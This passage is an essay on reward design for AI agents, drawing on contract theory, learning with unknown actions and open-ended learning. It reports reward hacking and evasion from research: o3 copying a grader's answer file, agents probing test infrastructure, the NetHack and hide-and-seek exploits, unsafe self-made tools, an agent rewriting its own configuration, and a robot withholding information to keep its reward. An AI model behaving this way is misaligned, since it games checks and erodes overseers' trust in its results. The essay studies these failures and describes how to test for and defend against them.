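Carroll's employer makes a single offer and commits to one share, and both restrictions matter. Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, found the best way to choose a contract at random. In the example above, the employer should draw a share between 0 and about 56 percent, with higher shares somewhat more likely, and then tell the worker the result. This raises the guarantee from 3.06 to about 4.39. Randomizing helps because a new action that does the most damage under one share does less under another, so no single set of actions can be the worst for every share. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* also concludes that each contract in the draw should be a fixed share, and shows that the gain over a single share can be arbitrarily large.

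The gain disappears if the worst set of actions can depend on the share drawn. The gain is also measured in profit after pay, and a designer who gives reward for free has no pay to save. The result therefore matters more to companies that hire AI agents than to those that train them.

Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, studies an employer who hires a series of workers and sees which action each one takes before writing the next contract. Suppose one of them reveals an action with an expected output of 20 and a cost of 2. If that action remains available, the best share for the last worker in the series falls from 44.7 to 31.6 percent and the guarantee rises from 3.06 to 9.35.

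Liu proves that if later workers may have new actions but never lose old ones, a fixed share is best at every stage, whatever contracts came before. If every worker has the same set of actions, a fixed share is still best at the start and after earlier fixed shares, but another kind of contract can be best after the employer has departed from them. This is because an employer who knows the set never changes can rule out any action that an earlier worker would have preferred to the one they took, while earlier choices rule out nothing if new actions can appear. An agent that keeps gaining tools has a growing set of actions, so a long record of good behaviour doesn't show that its next action will be good too.

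Liu's employer sees the action itself, including its cost and the probabilities of its results, which is more than most logs record. An employer who sees only results has to experiment with different contracts. Dütting and colleagues report bounds on how many trials this takes. Reducing the average loss from imperfect contracts to a tenth takes roughly 1,000 times as many trials if the employer uses only fixed shares. With arbitrary contracts and ten possible outcomes, it can take a trillion times as many. Fixed shares are easier to learn because setting the share slightly too high costs the employer only slightly more, while a small change in another kind of contract can make the worker switch to a much worse action.

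Workers may also have reasons to hide what they can do. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, consider an employer who wrongly believes that a worker has no actions beyond those the worker has shown. If the employer can't check costs, the worker can show an action with an expected output of 10 and claim that it costs 10 when it costs 2. The employer then expects to break even at best. In the model, the employer breaks ties in the worker's favour and pays 10 on average, so the worker gains 8 and the employer gets nothing.

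If the employer can check costs, the worker has to bear every cost they claim, but can still waste effort or hide better methods. Deng and Li prove that the worker can always get at least $1/e$, or about 37 percent, of the largest possible surplus. The employer's share can be arbitrarily small.

Carroll's contract protects the employer better against such a worker, because it already allows for unknown actions. Its guarantee still holds if the worker exaggerates a cost, since the worker's real gain is then higher than the employer thinks. But the worker can shrink the guarantee by claiming a higher cost. If the worker claims a cost of 8, the formula gives the worker a share of 89.4 percent and the employer a guarantee of only 0.11.

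An AI agent would have a reason to withhold information only if its present behaviour affected a later reward that it cared about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe such a case, in which a robot predicts that people may rewrite its reward and withholds information to keep the old one. An agent trained only to do well on the current task gains nothing by doing this.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

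The employer in Carroll's model can measure everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from the more common situation in which people can't put everything they want into a contract. Lawyers and economists call such a contract incomplete. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

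People leave gaps in contracts because they fail to think of something, because drafting more terms takes effort, or because a court couldn't verify whether someone had kept a term. Reward designers have similar reasons. They overlook side effects, they have limited engineering time, and nobody knows how to turn some goals into a reward an algorithm can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrongly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for gaps rather than treat each one as a drafting mistake.

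*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls this account mostly conceptual, and instead treats the choice of reward as an optimisation problem that a program can solve. The criticism is fair, because the analogy with contracts gives a designer no formula like Carroll's. But the analogy does address the harder part of the problem, which is what to do about things the reward doesn't measure.

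Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. It trains in an empty room, and after training somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because nothing in its reward concerns vases. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, knowing that courts, employers and other people would treat care for the client's property as part of the deal. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

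### How people fill the gaps

People sometimes leave a contract term open because they expect to know more later. They may plan to renegotiate, or rely on a court to decide. Both methods have counterparts in AI training, but they don't work equally well.

Renegotiation is the part of contracting that carries over best to reward design. Two people must agree on any change to a contract, and they bargain from the old one, so a worker who does well under it will want compensation. A developer can more easily write a new reward and retrain the system, provided that the developer notices the gap in the old reward and the system can't resist the change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that developers might have to "buy out" a more powerful system by making the new reward at least as attractive to it as the old one. They also discuss systems that are uncertain about their reward and so treat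 human corrections as useful information. The work they cite on both ideas is mainly theoretical.

A court fills a gap after the event, when it knows what happened. The nearest counterpart in training is a judge that scores the agent's behaviour. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In constitutional AI, a language model uses a short list of written principles to criticise and rewrite answers, and developers train on the results. In debate, models argue for different answers and a human picks the best-supported one. Such a judge can assess an action that nobody listed in advance, which a fixed test can't do.

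*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that legal systems have developed rules to keep interpretation consistent, while constitutional AI has largely gone without them. Models acting as judges may apply the same principles in significantly different ways, and the principles can conflict. One project that asked the public for principles received a proposal that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, and another that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A designer who relies on a judge to cover unknown actions therefore has to test how that judge resolves such conflicts.

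The agent may also influence the judge. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns agreements between AI agents, warns that how someone presents evidence can affect the judgement of even an expert both sides agreed on. This is a particular problem in training, where an agent earns reward for making poor work look good.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* also proposes AI assistants that would search a contract for gaps and show them to the parties before anyone signs. For example, a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, so a useless trip would satisfy every term. A reward designer could use the same method to look for useless results that score well, but the search would miss cases that depend on tools nobody has thought of.

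Implied terms are the hardest to reproduce. The mover has to predict that other people would disapprove of breaking the vase, and act on that prediction. Language models have made the prediction much easier than it was in 2018. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, argues that these models are very good at recovering what the parties to a human contract left unsaid. It expresses less confidence about contracts that machines write, because there may be no human intention to recover.

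A robot could predict that people would object to a broken vase and still gain nothing by avoiding it if its reward counted only boxes. A human mover who breaks the vase risks having to pay for the damage, losing future work, and feeling guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that outside penalties would be hard to apply to an AI system, and propose something closer to guilt, in which the system penalizes its own actions when it predicts that people would judge them wrong. Designers can approximate this by adding a judge's verdict to the reward, but the protection then depends on how good the judge is.

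Giving the robot a fixed penalty for broken vases wouldn't be enough either. Few people would mind about a vase if the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed, but they might mind very much if the vase were sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn how to find out what a particular community would condemn, which is different from learning one community's current rules. Stanczak and colleagues report that present models mostly reflect Western values.

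## Rewarding open-ended learners that keep finding new behaviour

Carroll's worker knows every available action, but the employer doesn't. A learning agent often doesn't know what it can do either, and has to find out by trying things. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) worked out in *MDPs with Unawareness* when such an agent can learn to act well. Their result is also relevant to how far a designer can trust a test in which nothing went wrong.

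### How an agent discovers an action

Their model is a Markov decision process in which the agent starts out knowing only some of its actions. A special explore action leaves the state unchanged but sometimes reveals an unknown action, which the agent can use from then on. The chance of a discovery is $D(j,t)$, where $j$ is the number of actions still hidden in that state and $t$ is the number of tries since the last discovery, counting the current one.

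This chance may rise with each failure, as when someone feels for the power button on a new phone and has fewer places left to check. It may also fall, as when a mathematician searches for a proof and begins to doubt that there is one. If the agent tests random points in a fixed space, the chance stays the same.

Suppose a hidden action is better than anything the agent knows, and no single try is certain to reveal it. Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent can learn to act nearly optimally if

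$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(1,t) = \infty,$$

and that no algorithm can guarantee this if the sum is finite. "Nearly optimally" refers to whatever reward function the agent has. For the coding agent, it would include discovering that it can edit the tests, and then editing them.

The reason lies in the chance that an action is still hidden after $t$ tries, which is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 - D(1,i)\bigr).$$

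The chance that an agent has still not found an action after $t$ tries is the product of its chances of missing it on each try. As $t$ grows, this product shrinks to zero if the chances of discovery sum to infinity, and otherwise levels off above zero. If the chance of discovery on try $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, the product is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which equals $1/(t+1)$, so the agent is certain to find the action eventually. If the chance is $1/(t+1)^2$, the product is $(t+2)/(2(t+1))$, which never falls below one half, so half of all runs never find the action, however long they last.

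| Failed tries | Still hidden if the chance is $1/(t+1)$ | Still hidden if the chance is $1/(t+1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 50.005% |

Even when discovery is certain, it can take a long time. Under the $1/(t+1)$ rule, 99 percent of runs find the action within 99 tries, but a few take so long that the average wait is infinite. Rong, Halpern and Saxena restate the condition for learning in a reasonable time in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020). The sum of the chances of discovery over the first $T$ tries must grow at least as fast as some multiple of $\log T$, which the $1/(t+1)$ rule just meets. They used the model to let a humanoid robot learn to walk, and it found both forward and backward gaits, including some that were inefficient or looked nothing like human walking.

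### What a clean test is worth

Suppose a designer thinks it equally likely that an agent has one harmful hidden action or none. The agent explores 99 times and finds nothing. Under the $1/(t+1)$ rule, the probability that the action exists drops from 50 percent to about 1 percent. Under the squared rule, it drops only to about 34 percent, because about half of all runs would find nothing even if the action existed.

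The designer also wants to know whether the agent will find the action after release. Suppose it keeps exploring until it has made 9,999 tries. If the action exists, the agent will find it with a probability of 99 percent under the $1/(t+1)$ rule, but only about 1 percent under the squared rule. Allowing for the chance that the action doesn't exist, the overall risk is low in both cases, at about 1 percent and 0.3 percent respectively. If testing couldn't find an action, more of the same searching is unlikely to find it.

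A reward function that earlier algorithms did not exploit may still fail when the search method changes. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to play NetHack with rewards based on a language model's judgments of progress. The environment recorded the agent as reaching the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, 40 percent of the time, though the agent had never left the first level. Earlier methods had often failed at this task. The agent had learned to eat a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate that nearby monsters were other creatures, and when one of them looked like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had run in the same environment without finding this trick, but that was little evidence that a better explorer would also miss it.

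A tester may also not know how many actions are hidden. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which the chance of finding anything on try $t$ is $1/(t+j)$, where a larger number of hidden actions, $j$, makes discovery harder. Their main theorems assume the reverse. In this example, if there are at most 10 hidden actions, 190 tries give at least a 95 percent chance of finding one if any exist. Without an upper limit, no number of tries is enough. An agent with 900 hidden actions, for instance, would find none in 100 tries 90 percent of the time. A designer can perhaps set an upper limit for a fixed toolkit, but not for an agent that writes its own tools.

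### Actions that arrive from outside

An agent can also receive new actions while it is learning, as a shop's recommendation system does whenever new products arrive. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) models this with an action set that grows between episodes and a fixed reward function that depends only on the state. Each new action earns reward through the states it leads to, so the designer doesn't have to score it. However, this also means the agent can start using an action that nobody has examined.

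One agent treats every action as a point in an underlying space. Part of its policy picks a point, and another part turns that point into an available action. The agent learns where an action belongs by looking at the states before and after a step and predicting which action came between them. This needs no reward, so the agent can place new actions without relearning everything.

The method relies on similar actions having similar effects. If $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the points for two actions, the assumption is that

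$$\lVert P(\cdot \mid s,e_i) - P(\cdot \mid s,e_j)\rVert_1 \le \rho\,\lVert e_i - e_j\rVert_1,$$

where $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state and $\rho$ is a constant. Chandak and colleagues then show that the best policy for the current actions falls short of the best policy for all possible actions by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\rho\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R_{\max},$$

where $\epsilon$ measures the gaps between the available actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. As new actions fill the gaps, the shortfall shrinks to zero. For new actions with no relation to the old ones, they see "very little hope" of using past experience.

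A designer can use the same assumption to judge how far an old review of the reward extends. If the right side of the first formula is 0.02 for a new action and a reviewed one, the probabilities they give to any set of next states differ by at most 1 percentage point. For the coding agent, a slightly different way of patching a program may be this close to a known patch. The bound gives no protection in the most important case, writing to the test file, because that action isn't close to anything the designer reviewed.

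### How designers reward open-endedness

Some designers want an agent to keep discovering things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system by what an observer can predict. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the system's product number $T$ after studying the first $t$ products. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

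$$E[\ell(t,T')] > E[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is learnable if studying more of its products always helps an observer predict later ones, so that $E[\ell(t',T)] < E[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t < t' < T$. An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. Static on a television stops being novel once the observer has learned its statistics, and a television that jumps between unrelated channels isn't learnable. AlphaGo is open-ended during training, because people get better by studying its play but its later versions still beat them.

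The definition doesn't specify what a designer should reward. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, point out that the reward in an open-ended search is usually a guess about which pressures will lead to something valuable. Biological evolution favours survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results. Such a reward is a much looser proxy than the share of tests a program passes, and designers are less able to predict what it will produce.

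Competition is one common choice. An opponent that keeps improving gives the agent a reason to keep learning, without the designer having to list tasks. But the reward depends on the result, not on how the agent achieved it. In StarCraft II, agents rewarded for winning skirmishes learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over their units and fought competently. Another system rewarded a program for creating conditions in which one agent did well and another did badly, which was meant to produce hard but possible tasks. In a robotics version, the program appeared to tell the two agents apart and pushed harder against one of them.

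Designers can also reward novelty directly. A programmer training an agent to play Pokémon Red rewarded it for every screen that looked unlike those it had already seen. The agent left the first room as intended, but then stayed in a part of town where moving water, flowers and people kept producing new screens. Raising the novelty threshold fixed the problem. In a project on walking robots, researchers rewarded new gaits and sorted them by how much each foot touched the ground. They assumed a robot couldn't move with no foot touching the ground. When they removed the rule that ended a trial after a fall, the robot dropped to the floor and slid along on its hips.

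A third approach is to favour tasks on which the agent is making progress. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) keeps two running averages of the agent's success on each task, one slower to react than the other. A large difference between them means the agent's performance is changing, so it trains on that task more often. Learning progress determines which tasks the agent is given, and therefore which rewards it can earn, while the reward itself is still for completing a task. This avoids tasks that are impossible or already mastered, but the agent could spend forever learning trivial variations, such as slightly different ways to arrange silverware.

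Zhang and colleagues ask a language model which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do, and multiply the training weight of the boring ones by 0.001. They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring variations and 1,023 extremely hard tasks. If the agent were progressing equally on all the interesting and boring tasks and not at all on the extremely hard ones, the interesting tasks would get 14 percent of its training without the language model and more than 99 percent with it. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained using learning progress alone.

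Training can also exploit a model's judgement. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required, to build a varied collection. In a run starting from only three puzzles, the writer began to add comments that claimed skills the code didn't need, and the labeller copied the claims. The collection looked varied but consisted largely of simple, unrelated code. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code. The test in OMNI is also incomplete, because the judge decides whether a task is interesting but doesn't check how the agent completes it.

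### Why a novelty bonus favours uncovered actions

A count-based bonus makes the conflict between novelty and oversight easy to see. Suppose that the agent's reward is

$$r(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)+1}},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has already taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The coding agent has repaired the program 99 times. It then gets a new tool that does nothing for the program, which leaves the share of passing tests at 0.4. With $\beta = 1$, the rewards are as follows.

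| Action | Earlier uses | Proxy reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full repair | 99 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| New tool, first use | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| New tool, second use | 1 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| New tool, third use | 2 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

A novelty bonus is always largest for actions the agent has never tried, which include any action that has just become available. By design, it therefore gives the largest bonus to actions the reward function does not cover, whether they are good or bad. The learning algorithm that Halpern and colleagues adapt favours new actions even more strongly, because it plans as though an action earned the maximum possible reward until the agent has tried it often enough to know its effects.

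The bonus fades, so it won't keep the agent using a worthless tool. But the agent could delete a database in just two uses, unless the designer adds a penalty for side effects that outweighs the bonus. If the new tool can edit the tests, the proxy reward is 1.0 every time, and the agent has a reason to keep using the tool after the bonus is gone. In that case, the bonus causes harm by ensuring that the agent discovers the flaw in the proxy.

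### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example of competition producing new behaviour is the hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues released in 2019, in which the seekers learned to ride boxes. Two teams played in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls, and the hiders got a head start. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them, but neither team earned reward for using objects.

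Baker and colleagues first had to stop the hiders from running away, so they added a fence and a penalty based on how far an agent went outside it. The hiders then learned to wedge blocks into room entrances and lock them there. The seekers responded by using ramps, the hiders locked the ramps, and the seekers began riding boxes.

Dharna and colleagues report that blocking doorways and climbing ramps were the kind of invention the researchers had hoped for. Riding a box depended on a quirk of the simulator. Both kinds of behaviour earned the same reward because both led to finding or hiding. Because the teams were competing, every successful trick also gave the other team a reason to look for a new one, so fixing one exploit didn't end the search.

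The penalty for leaving the arena shows how narrow such a fix can be. The hiders later found that they could push a ramp into a corner at the right angle and force it through the wall, where the seekers couldn't reach it. The penalty covered only agents that left the arena, so it didn't apply to removing the ramp.

### Agents that make their own tools

More recent agents can save what they invent. Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, writes programs for new skills, checks that they work and stores them in a library. Hughes and colleagues describe how it can then build later skills out of earlier ones. Each stored skill is a new action that the agent can use in situations where nobody has tested that skill.

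*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive file, and led the agent to write and store a tool. The second was similar but carried a security risk, such as an archive with a file path designed to overwrite a system file. Averaged over eight language models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of the second tasks, with rates for individual models ranging from 56 to 76 percent.

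The stored tool was unsafe in 34.5 percent of all cases. In the remaining failures, 31 percent of all cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a check. Inspecting each tool when the agent creates it would therefore miss almost half the failures. One agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records without removing ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient.

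Shao and colleagues chose every case to expose a particular weakness, and another language model judged the results, so the rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They also didn't test agents that wrote a new tool each time, which might have made similar mistakes. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers later ones such as GPT-5.2 and still found unsafe reuse of tools. It concluded that safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection.

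Agents did even worse with tools built from outside code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3 percent of the time. Telling it to assess the project's safety beforehand raised its refusal rate to 69 percent, but it still accepted almost a third.

Stored experience can have the same effect as a stored tool. In a simulation of customer service, an agent kept a record of its past actions and the ratings customers gave it. It behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to use refunds to get good ratings, and its safety score had collapsed. That one refund was enough to change the agent's behaviour without any training, because the ratings in its memory acted as a proxy reward.

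Some agents already acquire new behaviour outside the laboratory. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite reports on OpenClaw, an agent whose users share skills through a public registry. The registry grew to more than 5,400 skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. One OpenClaw agent reportedly set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

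### Whether safety has to come first

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended agents are unpredictable by definition, and that developers must therefore address their safety before deploying them. They start from the definition of novelty, under which an observer who stops learning at time $t$ will always find some later products harder to predict. A one-time safety review is limited in the same way, so approving an agent's current products does not guarantee that later ones will be safe.

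This is a good argument against permanently approving a system, but a weaker one for concluding that such systems can't be safe to deploy. A product can be hard to predict and still harmless, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment. The definition also requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting the system, which favours continuous review. They further claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. The growth of OpenClaw fits this claim but doesn't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable, since better automated checks might let a developer move faster at the same level of safety.

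Hughes and colleagues start from the opposite position, arguing that any superhuman AI has to be open-ended because it must discover things that no fixed collection of human data contains. They also think people will need such discoveries to manage the risks of AI. They list many dangers, including agents that exploit their rewards, but treat them as problems to solve while building the systems. Under their definition, a system is no longer open-ended if people can't understand and learn from what it produces. Keeping people informed is therefore part of making the system useful at all.

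That reasoning leaves out rare harmful cases. Learnability concerns average prediction error, and an observer's predictions can improve on average while missing the one product that does harm. Someone who watched Shao and colleagues' agents for long enough could learn to predict what kinds of tools they write and still overlook the missing check in one of them.

Current systems are also less open-ended than the definition requires. Hughes and colleagues note that AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion simulated tasks, began to level off in new abilities after about a month. A designer can therefore limit novelty by limiting the environment. This is much less effective for an agent with access to the internet, which Hughes and colleagues suggest as a training environment because it keeps growing.

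The practical disagreement depends on whether safety must come before further development or only before large-scale deployment. Sheth and colleagues mostly write about large-scale deployment, but in one place they ask for action before further development. Hughes and colleagues have a strong reply to this stricter demand. The right safety measures may depend on how a system works, they argue, so nobody can finish them before designing it. They have no such reply to the demand for safety before deployment, which is compatible with their proposal to pursue safety and open-endedness together.

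### What strict limits would cost

Sheth and colleagues suggest, among other things, keeping exploration close to behaviour that people already know to be safe. In Go, a similar rule might restrict a program to moves that resemble expert play, which would have ruled out AlphaGo's Move 37.

Restricting AlphaGo to human play would have lost much more than one move. David Silver, who led the project, describes its training as millions of small discoveries, each building on earlier ones. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, first rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. A program restricted to human play would have stopped at the standard sequences. Professionals now study the new ones, and Dharna and colleagues cite research showing that human players have improved as a result.

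Go also makes the case against limits look stronger than it is elsewhere. The rules fix every legal move in advance, the reward is winning, and the worst a bad move can do is lose the game. A limit would have had serious drawbacks and prevented no harm. Sheth and colleagues accept looser limits in games and art and want tighter ones in fields such as robotics and medicine, where a single failed experiment can injure someone.

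A designer can get some of the benefit at less risk by letting the agent explore freely where mistakes do little harm, and reviewing what it finds before using it elsewhere. The coding agent could try a new tool on a disposable copy of the program. The review has to judge actions by their results, because how strange an action seems is a poor guide to its worth. When AlphaGo played Move 37, DeepMind's commentator in London was taken aback, and the colleagues watching with him spent the next hour or two unsure what the program was doing. They might well have rejected the move if they had needed to approve it on sight.

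## Testing what added actions do to the intended result

A designer can test a new action by running the same agent with and without it, and checking how the reward and a separate measure of the intended result change. For the coding agent, this comparison would show that write access to the tests raises the reward, but the resulting program works in fewer of the cases users encounter.

### The procedure

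The first step is to list every tool, file, permission and outside service the agent can reach, including those provided for some other purpose. SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs, shows how easily people miss one. Developers fixed these bugs long ago, so an agent may be able to find the answer in the project's git history (the record of its changes) or on the code-sharing site GitHub. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that one model retrieved the existing fix in 63 percent of its successful repairs on this benchmark. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how its testers closed these routes. They hid the original history, gave the agent a fresh copy with a single entry, and blocked five GitHub addresses. They warn that they may have missed other routes.

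The second step is to run the agent with and without each addition, keeping the model, tasks, instructions and time limit the same. With ten additions, testing every combination would take 1,024 conditions. Adding each one alone to a bare agent, then removing each one alone from a fully equipped agent, needs only 22. Both sets of runs are useful because an exploit that needs two additions together won't appear when they are added singly, and removing one addition won't stop an exploit that the agent can reach by another route. Agents did switch routes in *Every Model Cheats*, where Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of security challenges and told them not to search the internet for solutions. Under the strictest instructions they cheated much less often, but the remaining cheating shifted towards probing the test infrastructure.

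The third step is to record two numbers for every run, the reward and a measure of the intended result that the agent can't influence. Kouremetis had each run audited. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating.

An agent can still score well on the independent measure for the wrong reason. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted a set of small grid puzzles into text. Each puzzle has a reward the agent sees and a hidden score for safe behaviour. In a puzzle about whether an agent accepts being switched off, one model got close to the best hidden score. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an object to collect and walked into it. Testers should therefore read some transcripts even when the reward and the hidden score both look fine.

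The last step is to compare how the two numbers changed.

| Reward | Intended result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The agent is making good use of the addition |
| Rises or stays level | Falls | The reward pays for something the designer doesn't want |
| Falls | Falls | The addition distracts or hinders the agent |
| Falls | Rises or stays level | The reward undervalues a good action |

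The case in the third row can occur. In *Proof-of-Use* (2025), adding a tool unrelated to the task substantially lowered a trained research agent's performance. The problem there is in the agent, so rewriting the reward to forbid the tool would be the wrong fix. The last row covers the coding agent that adds useful tests and loses reward because they expose real bugs.

### Finer control in a traffic simulator

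Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early controlled test of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine proxy rewards with known flaws for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, dosing insulin, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, then scored them on the true reward.

One of their experiments directly changed which actions the agent could take. In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few cars among many that drive like humans. The researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number $\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ gave the agent finer control. Halving $\varepsilon$ keeps every old acceleration and adds new ones in between. With the size of the agent's neural network fixed, finer control left the proxy reward roughly level while the true reward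 fell, so someone monitoring only the proxy reward would have missed the decline.

This is good evidence that adding actions can do harm by itself, but it comes from one simulator. A finer accelerator pedal is also a much smaller change than a new tool.

Most of their other experiments enlarged the neural network, which let the agent make better use of the actions it already had. In one, cars merged onto a highway, and the proxy rewarded high average speed when the designer wanted short journeys. Agents with small networks let the cars merge. Agents with larger networks stopped them on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the people on the ramp were stuck.

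The pandemic agent's proxy reward left out political harm. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. But people would have faced strict rules while few infections were visible, and Pan and colleagues counted the likely unrest as a political harm.

In both cases, the behaviour changed abruptly and the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions and built detectors for them. They found phase transitions with four of the nine proxies. With a fifth, for insulin dosing, larger networks also lowered the true reward, but without a sudden shift. If adding actions can also cause sudden shifts, a designer who grants permissions one by one could see no harm at first and then a great deal at the next step, which could not be predicted by extrapolating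 from the earlier ones.

With the other four proxies, larger networks did no harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Better agents shot less but survived longer, and they earned points by passing checkpoints, so the true reward went up as well. (Some agents instead found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could stay alive indefinitely without firing a shot.)

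Another Riverraid proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. Larger networks caused no trouble there either, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell. A reward that works when an agent is made stronger in one way can therefore fail when it is made stronger in another, so a reward that works with a larger model still needs a new test when the agent gets new tools.

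It is also not enough to check that the proxy and the true reward usually move together. The two were positively correlated in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, including cases where the agent exploited the proxy.

### Taking shortcuts away from language models

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 language models on longer office-style jobs. Each job had six steps and involved processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs or rebuilding damaged datasets. The agents could run shell commands and Python and could read and write files, but had no internet access. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the agent's workspace recomputed the correct answers, and a separate program checked the logs for shortcuts.

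In one task the agent had to pick certain entries out of a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls when done as intended. OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its workspace, found one that held the grader's precomputed answers, and copied them in two calls. The output was correct, so a check of the output alone would have passed it. Detecting the shortcut would require reading the record of the agent's tool calls or rerunning the task without the answer file.

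Exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8 percent for o3 and 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All the models had the same tools, so the tools can't explain these differences. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5 percent, without any exploits, so cheating wasn't necessary for success.

Thaman looked for the cause by comparing two sibling models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and the same initial training on text. Developers then trained V3 mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent, with a similar gap in all four kinds of work. Thaman acknowledges that the two models differ in everything that happened after the initial training, so reinforcement learning may not be the whole explanation. *Towards Understanding Specification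 Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found substantially more exploitation after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which gives that explanation some support. Whatever the cause, a tester who approved a set of tools for V3 would have had to test them again for R1-Zero.

Thaman then made the workspace harder to exploit. This is usually described as a defence, but it also tests the effect of the shortcuts by removing them rather than adding them.

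| Change to the workspace | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Fewer files within reach | 4.1% |
| Randomised file names and intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Protected grader and stricter checking of outputs | 3.8% |
| All four together | 0.8% |

Together, the four changes cut the exploit rate by 87.7 percent in relative terms, while the success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The starting exploit rate of 6.5 percent is higher than the 4.6 percent average of the 13 models' separate rates, so the two figures may not cover the same runs.

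Only some of these changes remove an action. Checking each step, for example, still lets the agent forge a file but stops the forgery from earning credit. Reducing file access comes closest to removing only one thing, and it cut exploits by 36.9 percent. Part of that drop is automatic, because an agent can't read a file that isn't there. The steady success rate under all four changes is more informative, since it means the agents could mostly do the work honestly without the shortcuts. With the answer file removed, the same agent solved the log task properly.

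### A shortcut in the data

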